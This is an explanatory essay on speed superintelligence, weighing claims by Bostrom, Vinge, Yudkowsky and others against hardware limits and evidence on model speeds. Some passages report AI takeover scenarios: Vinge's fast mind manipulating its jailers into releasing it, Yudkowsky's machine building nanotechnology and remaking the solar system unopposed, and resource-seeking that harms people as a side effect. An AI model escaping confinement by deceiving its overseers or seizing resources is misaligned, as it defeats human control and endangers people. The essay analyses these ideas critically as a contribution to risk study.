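# Would a machine that thinks much faster than humans reshape the planet in ways we cannot foresee?

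## The claim and the steps it depends on

Speed superintelligence is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a machine that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Several writers on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that such a machine, thinking thousands or millions of times faster than people, would transform the Earth in ways people could not predict. Parts of the idea date from the 1960s. Most of its proponents have meant it as a warning, though one, the scientist James Lovelock, was rather cheerful about it. The most common objection is that many things besides thinking limit how fast progress can happen.

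### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) quote his definitions in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general fields, far exceeds that of any existing thinking system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter", so it could have thoughts a human would not reach.

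*Superintelligence 5*, a discussion guide to the chapter in which Bostrom draws these distinctions, illustrates them with the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person working ten times faster than normal would find it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching side by side would finish only a little sooner than one. A cleverer searcher might guess at once where to look, or see that the question was badly put. One system can have all three advantages, and a thousand copies of a fast mind would have at least two, speed and numbers.

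The speed ratio is how many times faster a machine does a given piece of thinking than a human does. Subjective time is how long a human would need to do the same thinking as the machine, and it equals the speed ratio multiplied by the elapsed clock time. At a ratio of 10,000, the machine does 10,000 days of human thinking in one day, or about 27 years' worth. At a ratio of a million, it does about 2,700 years' worth.

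Bostrom's own illustrations, which *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces, start from a whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, which is plausible because four hours would give it about four and a half years of working time without sleep. At a million times human speed, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. In another of Bostrom's examples, a friend drops a teacup and the emulation, running at 10,000 times human speed, watches it fall towards the carpet for several hours. That is a slight overestimate, since a cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall a metre, which the emulation would experience as an hour and a quarter. Gravity does not speed up with the thinker, so a mind fast enough to gain years of thinking time could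 also spend years, as it experiences them, waiting for physical events.

### How the claim developed

The first part of the claim comes from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". He thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built within the twentieth century, and he expected the explosion to transform society "in an unimaginable way".

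Speed had only a small part in this. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* includes a passage in which Good guesses that computers will reach a pulse rate about a million times the brain's. He concludes that, despite that speed, the machine will probably still have to be "ultraparallel", carrying out a great many operations at once.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge added the idea that nobody could predict what would follow the event. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) observed that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection can work, while humans can simulate possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such simulations at far higher speeds would be as far removed from humans as humans are from the lower animals. He called this the Singularity, a point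 where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and reported that science-fiction writers, who extrapolated for a living, already felt "an opaque wall across the future". He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge put less weight on speed alone than some of his readers have. He called a mind that is humanlike but faster "weak superhumanity". He thought it would be enough to escape confinement, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than its jailers would, over some years of its own time, come up with helpful-sounding advice that led to its release. But he also asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand dog years, would arrive at any human insight. He thought the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from considering "strong superhumanity", which involves more than faster thinking.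 His claim that we cannot foresee that world therefore depends at least as much on better minds as on faster ones, and inferring it from speed alone requires a further step.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, gave speed a much more central role. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), he argued that physics permits a brain that computes a million times as fast as a human one. Such a mind would experience a subjective year in 31 seconds and a millennium in eight and a half hours. He anticipated the objection that it could still affect the world only at the speed of its manipulators, and called this a failure of imagination. Molecules interact in trillionths of a second or less, and he expected a mind with so much time to think between actions to look for the fastest way to get tools that work on a similar timescale. He suggested molecular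 nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom, and sketched a way to develop it in roughly a week. The machine could then potentially remake the solar system, with nobody able to oppose it.

He admitted that the route was only one he had thought up himself, and argued that a mind running a million times faster than a human's, with more than 19,000 subjective years in that week, might well find something better. This gives a second reason to expect surprise, different from Vinge's. Even if humans could understand the machine's ideas, they would not have had time to reach them.

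In *Superintelligence*, a short essay answering a question from the online magazine Edge, Bostrom (2009) gave the same millionfold figure for the speed of an artificial neuron. But he added that better architectures and learning algorithms, though harder to predict, might matter more than speed.

Lovelock estimated a smaller speed advantage. He was known for Gaia theory, which holds that the living and non-living parts of the Earth together keep the planet fit for life. His book *Novacene*, published in 2019 around his 100th birthday, is named for an age of electronic beings that design and build themselves, which he called cyborgs. In a passage reprinted in *James Lovelock at 100 … from AlphaGo to Novacene*, he wrote that cyborgs might in theory think a million times faster than people, but he judged this improbable in practice and settled on about 10,000 times. He estimated that people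 think and act about 10,000 times faster than plants, and in *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (Nautilus, 2020), an article adapted from the book, he wrote that cyborgs would probably see us "as we see plants". In his view, their world would be as hard for a human to grasp as ours is for a dog.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which also predicts that a superintelligence's industry could heat the Earth itself. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they write that the laws of physics permit minds tens of thousands of times faster than humans, if not millions or billions, and that existing hardware would allow a speedup of 10,000 times. They offer that figure as a bound on what is possible and do not say how anyone would build such a mind. They add that they have not yet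 counted any improvement in the quality of the thinking, and that quite small advantages in technology and planning have let groups such as the Spanish conquistadors dominate others.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, makes a milder version of the claim, without the solar system or the wall. It concludes that AI that can meaningfully substitute for human research labour would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. Thirty years of progress in three years is a tenfold acceleration, and thirty years in three months is a 120-fold acceleration. Both are far below 10,000. Thinking speed and the pace of progress are separate quantities, so the stronger claim needs some account of how faster thinking would lead to faster progress.

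### Six links

Written out in full, the inference runs through six statements:

1. Machines come to think much faster than humans.
2. The added speed yields better thought, or at any rate much more of it.
3. The thought yields new knowledge about the world.
4. The knowledge yields action in the world, through people, computers or physical equipment.
5. The action grows to industrial scale and then to a scale that alters the planet.
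6. Humans cannot foresee the result.

To say that fast thinking *implies* a transformed planet is to say that the transformation follows wherever there is such a thinker. This claim depends on every step from speed to thought, from thought to knowledge, from knowledge to action and from action to planetary change. It doesn't depend on whether anyone will ever build the machine, because it takes the machine's speed as given. That the change would be unforeseeable has to be shown separately, since the size of a change doesn't determine whether people can predict it. The flooding of a valley behind a new dam, for example, is enormous but quite predictable.

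A single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that fast thinking by itself implies a transformed planet. Suppose a mind runs at a million times human speed on a computer with no network connection, no machinery and nobody reading its output. It thinks for about 2,700 years every day, and the world outside stays as it was. Vinge would answer that such confinement would not hold in practice, because people build these machines to use what they produce. He may be right, but his answer relies on a premise about people that the claim about speed alone does not include.

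If a step in the argument fails, the machine could still transform the planet, but anyone who expects this has to give a reason other than its speed. Humans have changed the atmosphere and much of the land surface while thinking at human speed. A machine with better ideas might do more than one with faster ideas, and so might a large number of machines running at ordinary speed.

Most people who make the claim would probably accept "makes very likely" in place of "implies". Even then, the uncertainty in each step compounds. If each of the four steps from speed to planetary change has a 90 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones have held, the chance that all four hold is about 66 per cent (0.9⁴). At 70 per cent each, it is about 24 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the probability of any of the four steps. Before setting out his own scenario,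 Yudkowsky warned that people often judge a detailed story more probable than a bare one, although each added detail can only make it less probable. He also argued that a capable machine that found one path blocked would choose another, so the chance that some path works may be much higher than the chance for any single path a human can write down.

The middle steps of the argument depend a good deal on a premise Bostrom stated in 2009, that human brainpower is arguably the chief factor limiting how fast civilisation develops. If so, faster thinking should speed up nearly everything, at least at first. Once thinking is fast and plentiful, something else becomes the chief limit. The critics' disagreements with the claim's supporters, and with one another, are mostly about what that limit would be and how soon it would slow progress.

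- Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, objects that experiments take their own time however fast the experimenter thinks.
- The economist Robin Hanson accepts that machines could make the economy grow far faster, but expects the growth to spread across many firms and owners, with no single machine running ahead of the rest.
- Maciej Cegłowski, a software developer, set out the case for superintelligence as a series of numbered premises in Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, and he doubts in particular that intelligence turns so readily into power.
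- The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that organisations and institutions set the pace at which a technology changes the world.
- Anders Sandberg, a futurist with no general hostility to such ideas, came away from a workshop on intelligence explosions struck by how confident some participants were about the speed of self-improvement, as IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* reports in the course of arguing against the limits he had listed.

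### "Could" and "would"

All of this concerns what a fast machine could do. To claim that it *would* reshape the planet, we must also assume that it has aims whose pursuit would change the planet and that nobody stops it. Yudkowsky himself cautions in the 2008 chapter against inferring motive from capability. For instance, a machine able to improve itself would not necessarily choose to.

The usual argument that such a machine would reshape the planet, and not just that it could, doesn't assume any particular motive. More energy and matter make very different goals easier to reach, from proving theorems to making as much as possible of some product. A machine pursuing almost any large goal would therefore have a reason to acquire both, and could damage forests, oceans or people as a side effect, without malice. In Yudkowsky's version, the machine neither hates nor loves you, but it has other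 uses for your atoms. The argument depends on the goal being open-ended and on the machine placing little value on what it displaces. Lovelock assumed a similar gap in speed but expected nearly the opposite. His cyborgs would live on the same planet as humans and need it cool, so, as he told BBC Science Focus, they would join humans in keeping it cool, perhaps by putting up mirrors to reflect some of the sunlight.

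## How much faster machines could think

### Transistors and neurons

The claim that machines will come to think much faster than humans rests mainly on a comparison between neurons and transistors, the electronic switches in a computer chip. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a transistor can switch on and off billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. If we take one billion for the transistor, the raw ratio is ten million:

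10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10⁷

When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical pulse called a spike. One spike does more than one switch of a transistor, because a spike can vary in strength and other signals can affect it along its route. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore allow 1,000 switches per spike, which leaves a speed ratio of 10,000 to 1.

They mean 1,000 switchings in a row. Switchings that happen at the same time take no longer than one, so a machine could use many transistors per neuron without losing speed. Only steps that have to wait for earlier ones slow it down. They imagine a device in which one bank of transistors records which neurons are firing and hard-wired circuits work out which will fire next. It would run at transistor speed, but they think it would probably be too crude to do a brain's work, and it could not learn. They add the 1,000 steps to allow for the missing detail.

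The allowance covers only the information that a spike passes on. A neuron also has to combine signals from many others before it fires, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that scientists do not agree on how many transistors it would take to reproduce that. They would be surprised if the shortest possible chain had well over 1,000 steps. The speed ratio depends directly on this guess. A chain of 100,000 steps would leave a ratio of only 100.

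Bostrom made a similar comparison in *Superintelligence*, in a passage that AI Impacts reprints in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. He compared neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with a microprocessor running at 2 billion cycles a second, which again gives a ratio of ten million. He also noted that nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres per second or less, while light carries them between processors at 300 million metres per second, about 2.5 million times faster. He argued that because neurons are so slow, anything the brain does in under a second can't involve much more than a hundred sequential operations, and perhaps only a few dozen.

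The argument's best point is probably that if a second of human thought is only about a hundred steps deep, a machine that could carry out each step quickly would finish much sooner. But nearly 100 billion neurons can take part in each step, and a machine has to match that width as well as the depth.

### From switching to thinking

Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that it might take hundreds of transistors to represent the state of one neuron. A whole brain would then need tens of trillions of transistors, not counting those for the connections between neurons. According to *WaferLLM* (2025), a chip made from an entire silicon wafer holds trillions, so the neurons alone might need ten such chips or more. That would be expensive but not impossible. Ordinary computers are cheaper because they reuse the same circuits for different parts of the calculation, but they lose much of their speed fetching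 the numbers for each part from memory.

Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, show how this works. They produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word (about three quarters of an English word on average). Each token depends on the ones before it, so the model cannot start on the next until it has finished the last. For every token, the chip also has to read through the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simple upper limit for a single stream of text:

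tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

Here the bandwidth is the amount of data the chip can read from memory each second. For a small model on a phone, the formula gives about 19 tokens per second, close to what current phones achieve.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates the maximum speed of a larger model, with 70 billion weights. The model takes up 140 gigabytes, and Nvidia's A100 chip reads about 2,000 gigabytes per second, so one stream can run at no more than 14.3 tokens per second. The chip could do 156 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, but generating text requires only one. Its arithmetic circuits are therefore idle more than 99 per cent of the time, and faster transistors there would make almost no difference.

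An engineer can spread the weights over several chips so that each has less to read. But a model processes each token through a series of layers, and the chips have to exchange results at every layer. Past a certain point, adding chips therefore makes a single response slower. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) concludes that, for large models spread over many chips, these communication delays limit speed more than memory bandwidth does. The best times it cites for Google's PaLM models, from 2022, are 4 milliseconds per token (250 tokens per second) for the model with 8 billion weights and 32 milliseconds (31 tokens per second) for the one with 540 billion.

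The chipmaker Cerebras tries to avoid both problems by using a whole wafer as one chip and keeping the weights beside the circuits that use them. Describing how it serves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Cerebras (2026) reports that each wafer has 44 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 21 million gigabytes per second, so it could read its entire memory in about two millionths of a second. Yet the model runs at up to 750 tokens per second, or about 1,300 millionths of a second per token. Unless the model fills hundreds of wafers, most of that time must go to something other than reading weights, presumably working through the layers and passing results between wafers.

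Software can shorten the chain of serial steps a little. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* reports that this gives a speedup of two to three times. *LIMINAL* (2025), an analysis of the hardware limits on leading models, estimates that current and near-term technology could sustain 1,000 to 2,500 tokens per second. It finds that reaching 10,000 would require new algorithms as well as new hardware.

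Even a machine built quite differently would have to send signals from one side to the other. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, points out that the distance between a mind's main parts limits how quickly it can respond as a whole. Bostrom's figures allow a rough estimate of this limit. If a thought takes as many trips across the machine as across a brain, and signals travel 2.5 million times faster, a machine that thinks 10,000 times faster than a brain can be at most 250 times as wide. For a brain 15 centimetres across, that is a little under 40 metres, and at a million times human speed it shrinks to a little under 40 centimetres. A machine that needed fewer trips per thought could be larger.

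Energy use also limits how fast a machine could think. Takahashi estimates that the brain does about 10¹⁶ calculations per second on about 10 watts, though estimates of the calculation rate differ by several orders of magnitude. A machine as efficient as the brain would need 100 kilowatts to think 10,000 times faster. To think a million times faster, it would need 10 megawatts, which is less than many factories use.

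Present chips are far less efficient than that. If one of the brain's calculations corresponds to one arithmetic operation on a chip, matching a brain would take 32 A100s at peak output, and thinking 10,000 times faster would take about 320,000. A cluster of that size would fill a data centre much wider than 40 metres. Chips could still improve a lot, though, because by Takahashi's figures a modern switch uses over 3,000 times the minimum energy that thermodynamics requires to erase one bit.

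Yudkowsky and Soares were asking what physics permits, so none of this refutes them. But it means their figure of 10,000 applies to a machine with enough dedicated, closely packed hardware to carry out every step of a thought at once, and nobody has built such a machine.

### How fast models run now

People speak at roughly 150 words a minute (about 3.3 tokens per second), read silently at about 240 (about 5.3 tokens per second) and type at about 40 (about 0.9 tokens per second).

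Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently of the companies that make them, measured the speed of OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting. The model produced 54 tokens per second in one test and 71 in a later one. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports a speed of 52.8 tokens per second for Claude Opus 5, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

Both companies also sell faster service. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* offers GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the usual speed, and Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation describes the same speedup for several Claude models, with no change in capability. The gain is mainly in how fast the text comes out once it has started, rather than in the wait beforehand.

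Special chips run models even faster. OpenAI's *Ultrafast mode preview* announced that a limited group of customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware at up to 14 times standard speed. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model* reported 981 tokens per second for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. A smaller OpenAI model passed 1,000 tokens per second in February, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026).

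| Model and service | Tokens per second | Times human speech | Times human typing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, highest setting | 54–71 | 16–21 | 60–80 |
| Claude Opus 5, standard | 53 | 16 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | up to about 130 | 40 | 150 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 225 | 840 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | 290 | 1,100 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,000 | over 300 | over 1,100 |

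Speech and typing are poor measures of thinking speed, since people often think faster than they can talk. According to a comment on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the AI 2027 forecast estimates that human thought runs at 10 to 20 tokens per second. This estimate is a guess, because nobody knows how to measure the speed of thought. If it is about right, Astra at 71 tokens per second thinks only about four to seven times as fast as a person, and Ultrafast at its peak about 40 to 75 times as fast.

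The same guess shows why switching ten million times faster than neurons doesn't let chips think ten million times faster than people. A neuron firing a hundred times a second fires five to ten times while a person thinks one token, while a chip whose clock ticks a billion times a second ticks about 14 million times between Astra's tokens. To think 10,000 times faster than a person, a model would need to produce 100,000 to 200,000 tokens per second, at least 130 times Ultrafast's peak. Part of the shortfall reflects what customers will pay for, so we can't infer the physical limit from current speeds.

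### Time on whole tasks

A model that types 60 times faster than a person finishes a job less than 60 times faster. The best general comparison comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a collection of measurements on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than skilled humans on the tasks they complete successfully. It gives no exact ratio because the time varies a great deal with the company running the model and how the tester sets it up.

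METR attributes the agents' lead only partly to raw speed. Agents also take fewer actions, look up less and often write a program in one go where a person would build it up by trial and error. The comparison leaves out tasks at which the agents fail. METR also thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people it hired came to each task with little background. An employee who already knew the project would be quicker, so the agents' lead would be smaller.

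METR's best-known figure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which an AI agent has a given chance of success, usually 50 per cent. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, but the agent itself may need twenty minutes or less. The horizon is therefore not a measure of speed. If it grows to four hours, the agent can do harder tasks but may not think any faster.

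How long a model takes to finish a task depends as much on how many tokens it uses as on how fast it produces them. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied on its overall index of model ability. Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable used 78,000, so at equal speed Fable would take nearly three times as long to produce its output. Many of these tokens are reasoning the models produce before they answer. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports a wait of 214 seconds for the first token of Astra's answer on its highest setting, and an average time of 19.2 minutes per index task. It gives no human times for comparison.

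Agents also spend time on things other than producing text. OpenAI estimated how long Codex-Spark takes on a coding task by adding up the time to write the output, read the input and run tools such as test programs, plus network delays. A faster chip shortens only some of these. Cerebras reports that Ultrafast finished a sample of legal, financial and engineering tasks 5.6 times faster than the standard service, and questions from a very difficult academic exam 6.9 times faster. Cerebras sells the chips, so it has an incentive to choose favourable examples, and even these speedups are well below 14 times.

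The shortfall fits Amdahl's law, the rule that the time taken by the other parts of a process limits how much speeding up one part can speed up the whole. If Ultrafast made text generation 14 times faster and changed nothing else, an overall gain of 5.6 times would mean that generation had taken about 88 per cent of the original time. The other 12 per cent would remain however fast the chip became, so even instant text generation would make these tasks less than nine times faster.

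### One fast copy or many slower ones

A fixed amount of hardware can run one copy of a model as fast as possible or many copies more slowly. The many copies usually produce far more in total, because each time a chip reads the weights from memory, it can use them for many separate streams of text. This uses arithmetic circuits that would otherwise be idle.

Suppose four A100s share a model with 70 billion weights, compressed to one byte each. The weights take up 70 gigabytes, and the four chips together read 8,000 gigabytes per second, so a single copy could produce at most 114 tokens per second, even if the chips lost no time communicating. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* gives a total of 2,621 tokens per second for this kind of set-up serving 128 streams at once, or about 20 per stream. The owner can have one copy that thinks up to six times faster, or 128 slower copies that together produce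 about 23 times as much.

Customers face the same choice through prices. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported that when Anthropic launched fast mode on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, it charged up to six times the standard rate for 2.5 times the speed. At the top rate, a fast copy cost 15 times as much per hour as a standard one (6 × 2.5). For the same money, a customer could have run 15 standard copies and received six times as much text. The fast-mode price per million output tokens has since fallen from $150 on Opus 4.6 to $40 on the newer Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide for its coding tool still recommends standard speed for long autonomous tasks and reserves fast mode for work in which a person is waiting.

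Some buyers want speed on a large scale. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) mentions a deal between OpenAI and Cerebras for 750 megawatts of computing. But OpenAI says ordinary graphics chips (GPUs) still deliver the most cost-effective tokens for general use.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "powerful AI" that would run as millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the outside world might slow it down. He based the range on the models of 2024. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he noted that those models read a page in a couple of seconds and wrote one in about 20. For a page of 500 words, that is about 60 times faster than a person reads and nearly 40 times faster than a person types.

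He added that larger models had slowed these systems down about as much as better chips had sped them up. This still looks roughly right for standard service. A page in 20 seconds is about 33 tokens per second, and Astra now produces about twice that. On its highest setting, though, it may reason for more than three minutes before it starts the page. Amodei is not always consistent about the figure. Later in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes in a single sentence that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than humans and that they would take ten cognitive actions for each of ours.

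Even 100 times human speed is only a hundredth of Yudkowsky and Soares's figure of 10,000. Running many copies can make up for the lower speed in total output. A million copies at ten times human speed would do ten million days of human thinking a day, a thousand times as much as a single mind running at 10,000 times human speed. But each copy would still get through no more than ten days' worth of consecutive steps a day.

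## What speed alone adds to thinking

### A dog at high speed

A machine that fits years of thinking into a day benefits only if the extra thinking produces new insight. Vinge's example of a dog's mind running at high speed suggests that it might not, though he allowed that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. On this view, the dog is limited by the kind of mind it has, and extra time cannot make up for that.

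Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, turned the example into what he called the "Fast Thinking Dog" argument. A dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Human intelligence depends on years of experience and training, and Walsh, a computer scientist, thought it far from clear that a higher clock speed could replace them. In 2016 he still thought machines would pass the human level in 30 or 40 years, but through slow and painful programming, without runaway growth.

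The claim concerns a mind that can already do what a human mind can, and human thought accumulates. People can write down a result, and they or others can build on it later. Mathematics has grown this way for the roughly 2,300 years since Euclid, while human brains have hardly changed. At 10,000 times human speed, 2,300 years of thinking would take 84 days, and at a million times it would take about 20 hours. A mind no cleverer than a good mathematician could therefore reach results that no human mathematician reaches in a lifetime.

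This reply is largely right, but the comparison with history overstates what a lone fast thinker could do. Many thousands of people developed that mathematics. Younger ones dropped ideas that their elders clung to, and astronomy and engineering kept supplying new problems. One mind thinking alone for 2,300 years might keep returning to the same ideas. Vinge himself guessed that a merely fast mind would "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time. At his speed ratio of a million, however, each of those weeks contains more than 19,000 years of thinking, so even a mind that burned out that soon would have had several times the 2,300 years that the mathematics took.

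The reply also shows only that results accumulate, not that the thinker gets smarter. Walsh observes that people get better at a particular task much more easily than they get better at learning in general. Scores on intelligence tests have risen only slowly over the past century, while knowledge has grown enormously. Centuries of fast thought might likewise give a machine vast knowledge but leave its ability to add to that knowledge about the same. The knowledge would be enough for many purposes, but the machine, like the dog, would still be unable to solve a problem that needs an idea its mind can't have.

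### Speeding up the thinker or the world

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, separates speed from intelligence by asking what speeds up. He considers an agent (anything that observes and acts on its surroundings) and its environment. If both speed up by the same factor, they interact just as before, and the only difference is that they finish sooner by an outside clock.

If the environment speeds up but the agent does not, the agent receives more information between actions. Its decisions become better informed, provided it has enough computing power to process that information. Hutter gives the example of a worker who would get more done if slow colleagues responded faster.

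If only the agent speeds up, it receives fewer observations per hour of its own thinking but has longer to reflect on each one, so its decisions become better reasoned. Hutter suspects that this improvement also has a limit, because limited information supports only so many conclusions. A detective who thought 10,000 times faster than everyone else could spend the equivalent of 27 years going over the witness statements before the laboratory report arrived the next day. The first year might well help, but the later ones would probably add little.

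Hutter also considers two programs that always give the same output for the same input, and asks whether the faster one is more intelligent. He leaves the question open and concludes that the boundary between speed and intelligence is not easy to draw.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, thinks running time matters. He imagines a version of ChatGPT that takes a year to answer each question. The wait would probably lower our opinion of its intelligence, however impressive the answers. He conjectures that a program counts as intelligent only if its running time stays below a limit that depends on the length of the input.

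A limit of this kind is only a threshold, however. It rules out a program that takes a year, but doesn't rank one that answers in a thousandth of a second above one that takes a second. Fox's formal model is the Turing machine, an idealised computer whose running time is a count of steps. His conjecture favours efficient methods, but a faster chip running the same program takes just as many steps, so by his measure it is no more intelligent.

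Speed matters more when time is limited. If two chess programs would choose the same moves given enough time, the faster one is still the better player with a clock running, because the slower one has to cut its search short or lose on time. In any contest with a deadline, a faster copy of a mind will act differently from a slower one, and usually better.

Hutter's distinction implies that a society of minds inside a computer could speed up enormously without anyone, inside or outside, witnessing an increase in intelligence. If the computer speeds up everything in the society equally, the inhabitants notice nothing unless they can see the outside world, where people would appear to slow down but not to become any stupider. People outside see the society speed up until they can no longer follow it, even in slow-motion replay. Eventually they can measure only coarse statistical properties,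 and Hutter doubts that they would still connect what they saw with intelligence.

The same distinction bears on a well-known argument for runaway progress, which Hutter quotes from an early essay of Yudkowsky's. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that the researchers are themselves programs running on the latest computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on:

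2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After four years the speed would be infinite, which Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent. Even before then, the series of speedups would not make the researchers cleverer. The calculation also assumes that designing and building the next computer takes only thinking time.

### Where extra thinking pays

In noughts and crosses, a player can easily learn a perfect strategy, after which extra thought won't improve the results. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to follow every possible line of play to the end of the game, but Hutter points out that this search is far too large for anyone to carry out, so a chess player can always use more time. He thinks the real world is vastly richer than chess. He doubts that humans are already close to the highest possible intelligence, but can't rule it out.

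How much a faster thinker gains depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. Suppose a machine can just manage problems of size 100 in a given time, and then becomes 10,000 times faster:

| Work needed for a problem of size n | Largest size before | Largest size after |
|---|---|---|
| Grows in proportion to n | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Grows as n² | 100 | 10,000 |
| Grows as n³ | 100 | about 2,150 |
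| Grows as 2ⁿ | 100 | 113 |

Searching through possible moves or plans usually belongs in the bottom row, because each further step multiplies the possibilities. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Looking d moves ahead, counting White's and Black's moves separately, means examining about 35ᵈ positions. A 10,000-fold speed-up therefore adds

log 10,000 ÷ log 35 ≈ 2.6 moves

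to the depth of the search. A million-fold speed-up adds 3.9. In Go, with about 250 legal moves in a typical position, the gains are 1.7 and 2.5.

Good players do not examine every move. A player who could safely discard all but six moves in each position would see about twice as far, for the same work, as one who examined all 35. If the player who examines all 35 looks ten moves ahead, better judgement extends this to about twenty, while a 10,000-fold speed-up extends it to between twelve and thirteen. The two advantages also reinforce each other, since the same speed-up adds about five moves for a player who considers only six per position.

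Walsh argues more generally that even exponential growth in computing power cannot keep up with problems whose difficulty grows faster still, and that no amount of speed helps with undecidable problems, for which no program can give the right answer in every case. He concedes that many of these limits apply to the worst cases and that rules of thumb are often good enough for AI, but he expects those to have limits too.

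A fast thinker can also use its time to look for a better method than brute search. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that AI had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve a certain kind of problem. If the disproof is correct, faster algorithms for such problems exist. Even an algorithm that only halved the exponent, from 2ⁿ to 2ⁿᐟ², would raise the largest solvable size from 100 to 200, whereas the 10,000-fold speed-up raised it only to 113. The possibility of better methods is probably the best answer to Walsh, since a mind with a great deal of time could find many of them if it were capable enough.

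Extra thought is most reliable when the thinker can check an answer without leaving its desk. Suppose each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and the thinker recognises a correct solution when it has one. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt at a problem has a one in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 attempts will produce at least one success 63 per cent of the time. If the chance is one in 100 million, 10,000 attempts succeed only about once in 10,000 times. If the chance is zero, as for a dog at a chessboard, they never succeed. A thinker that already succeeds half the time needs only ten attempts to reach 99.9 per cent, so most of the extra speed is wasted. Speed therefore helps most with problems that a single attempt rarely solves but thousands of attempts might. Even then, a thinker that cannot check its answers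 may have no good way of choosing among 10,000 candidates.

Longer reasoning can be more productive than repeated attempts because each step can build on the last, and AI companies have deliberately pursued it. In July 2025, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that the company's o1 model had thought for seconds, its Deep Research system for minutes and a new experimental model for hours (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*, 2025). The new model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. But these were different systems with different training, so we can't tell from this sequence how much of the improvement came from the extra time.

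The contest also hints at the limits of extra thinking time. The model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, like the human contestants. If it thought ten times faster than they did, it had 45 hours of subjective time in each session, and it still failed on the sixth problem. Comparisons between models also suggest that longer reasoning is not always better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied on Artificial Analysis's index, although Fable used nearly three times as many tokens. A clean test of how much extra time helps would give one model the same questions with different time limits and keep everything else fixed.

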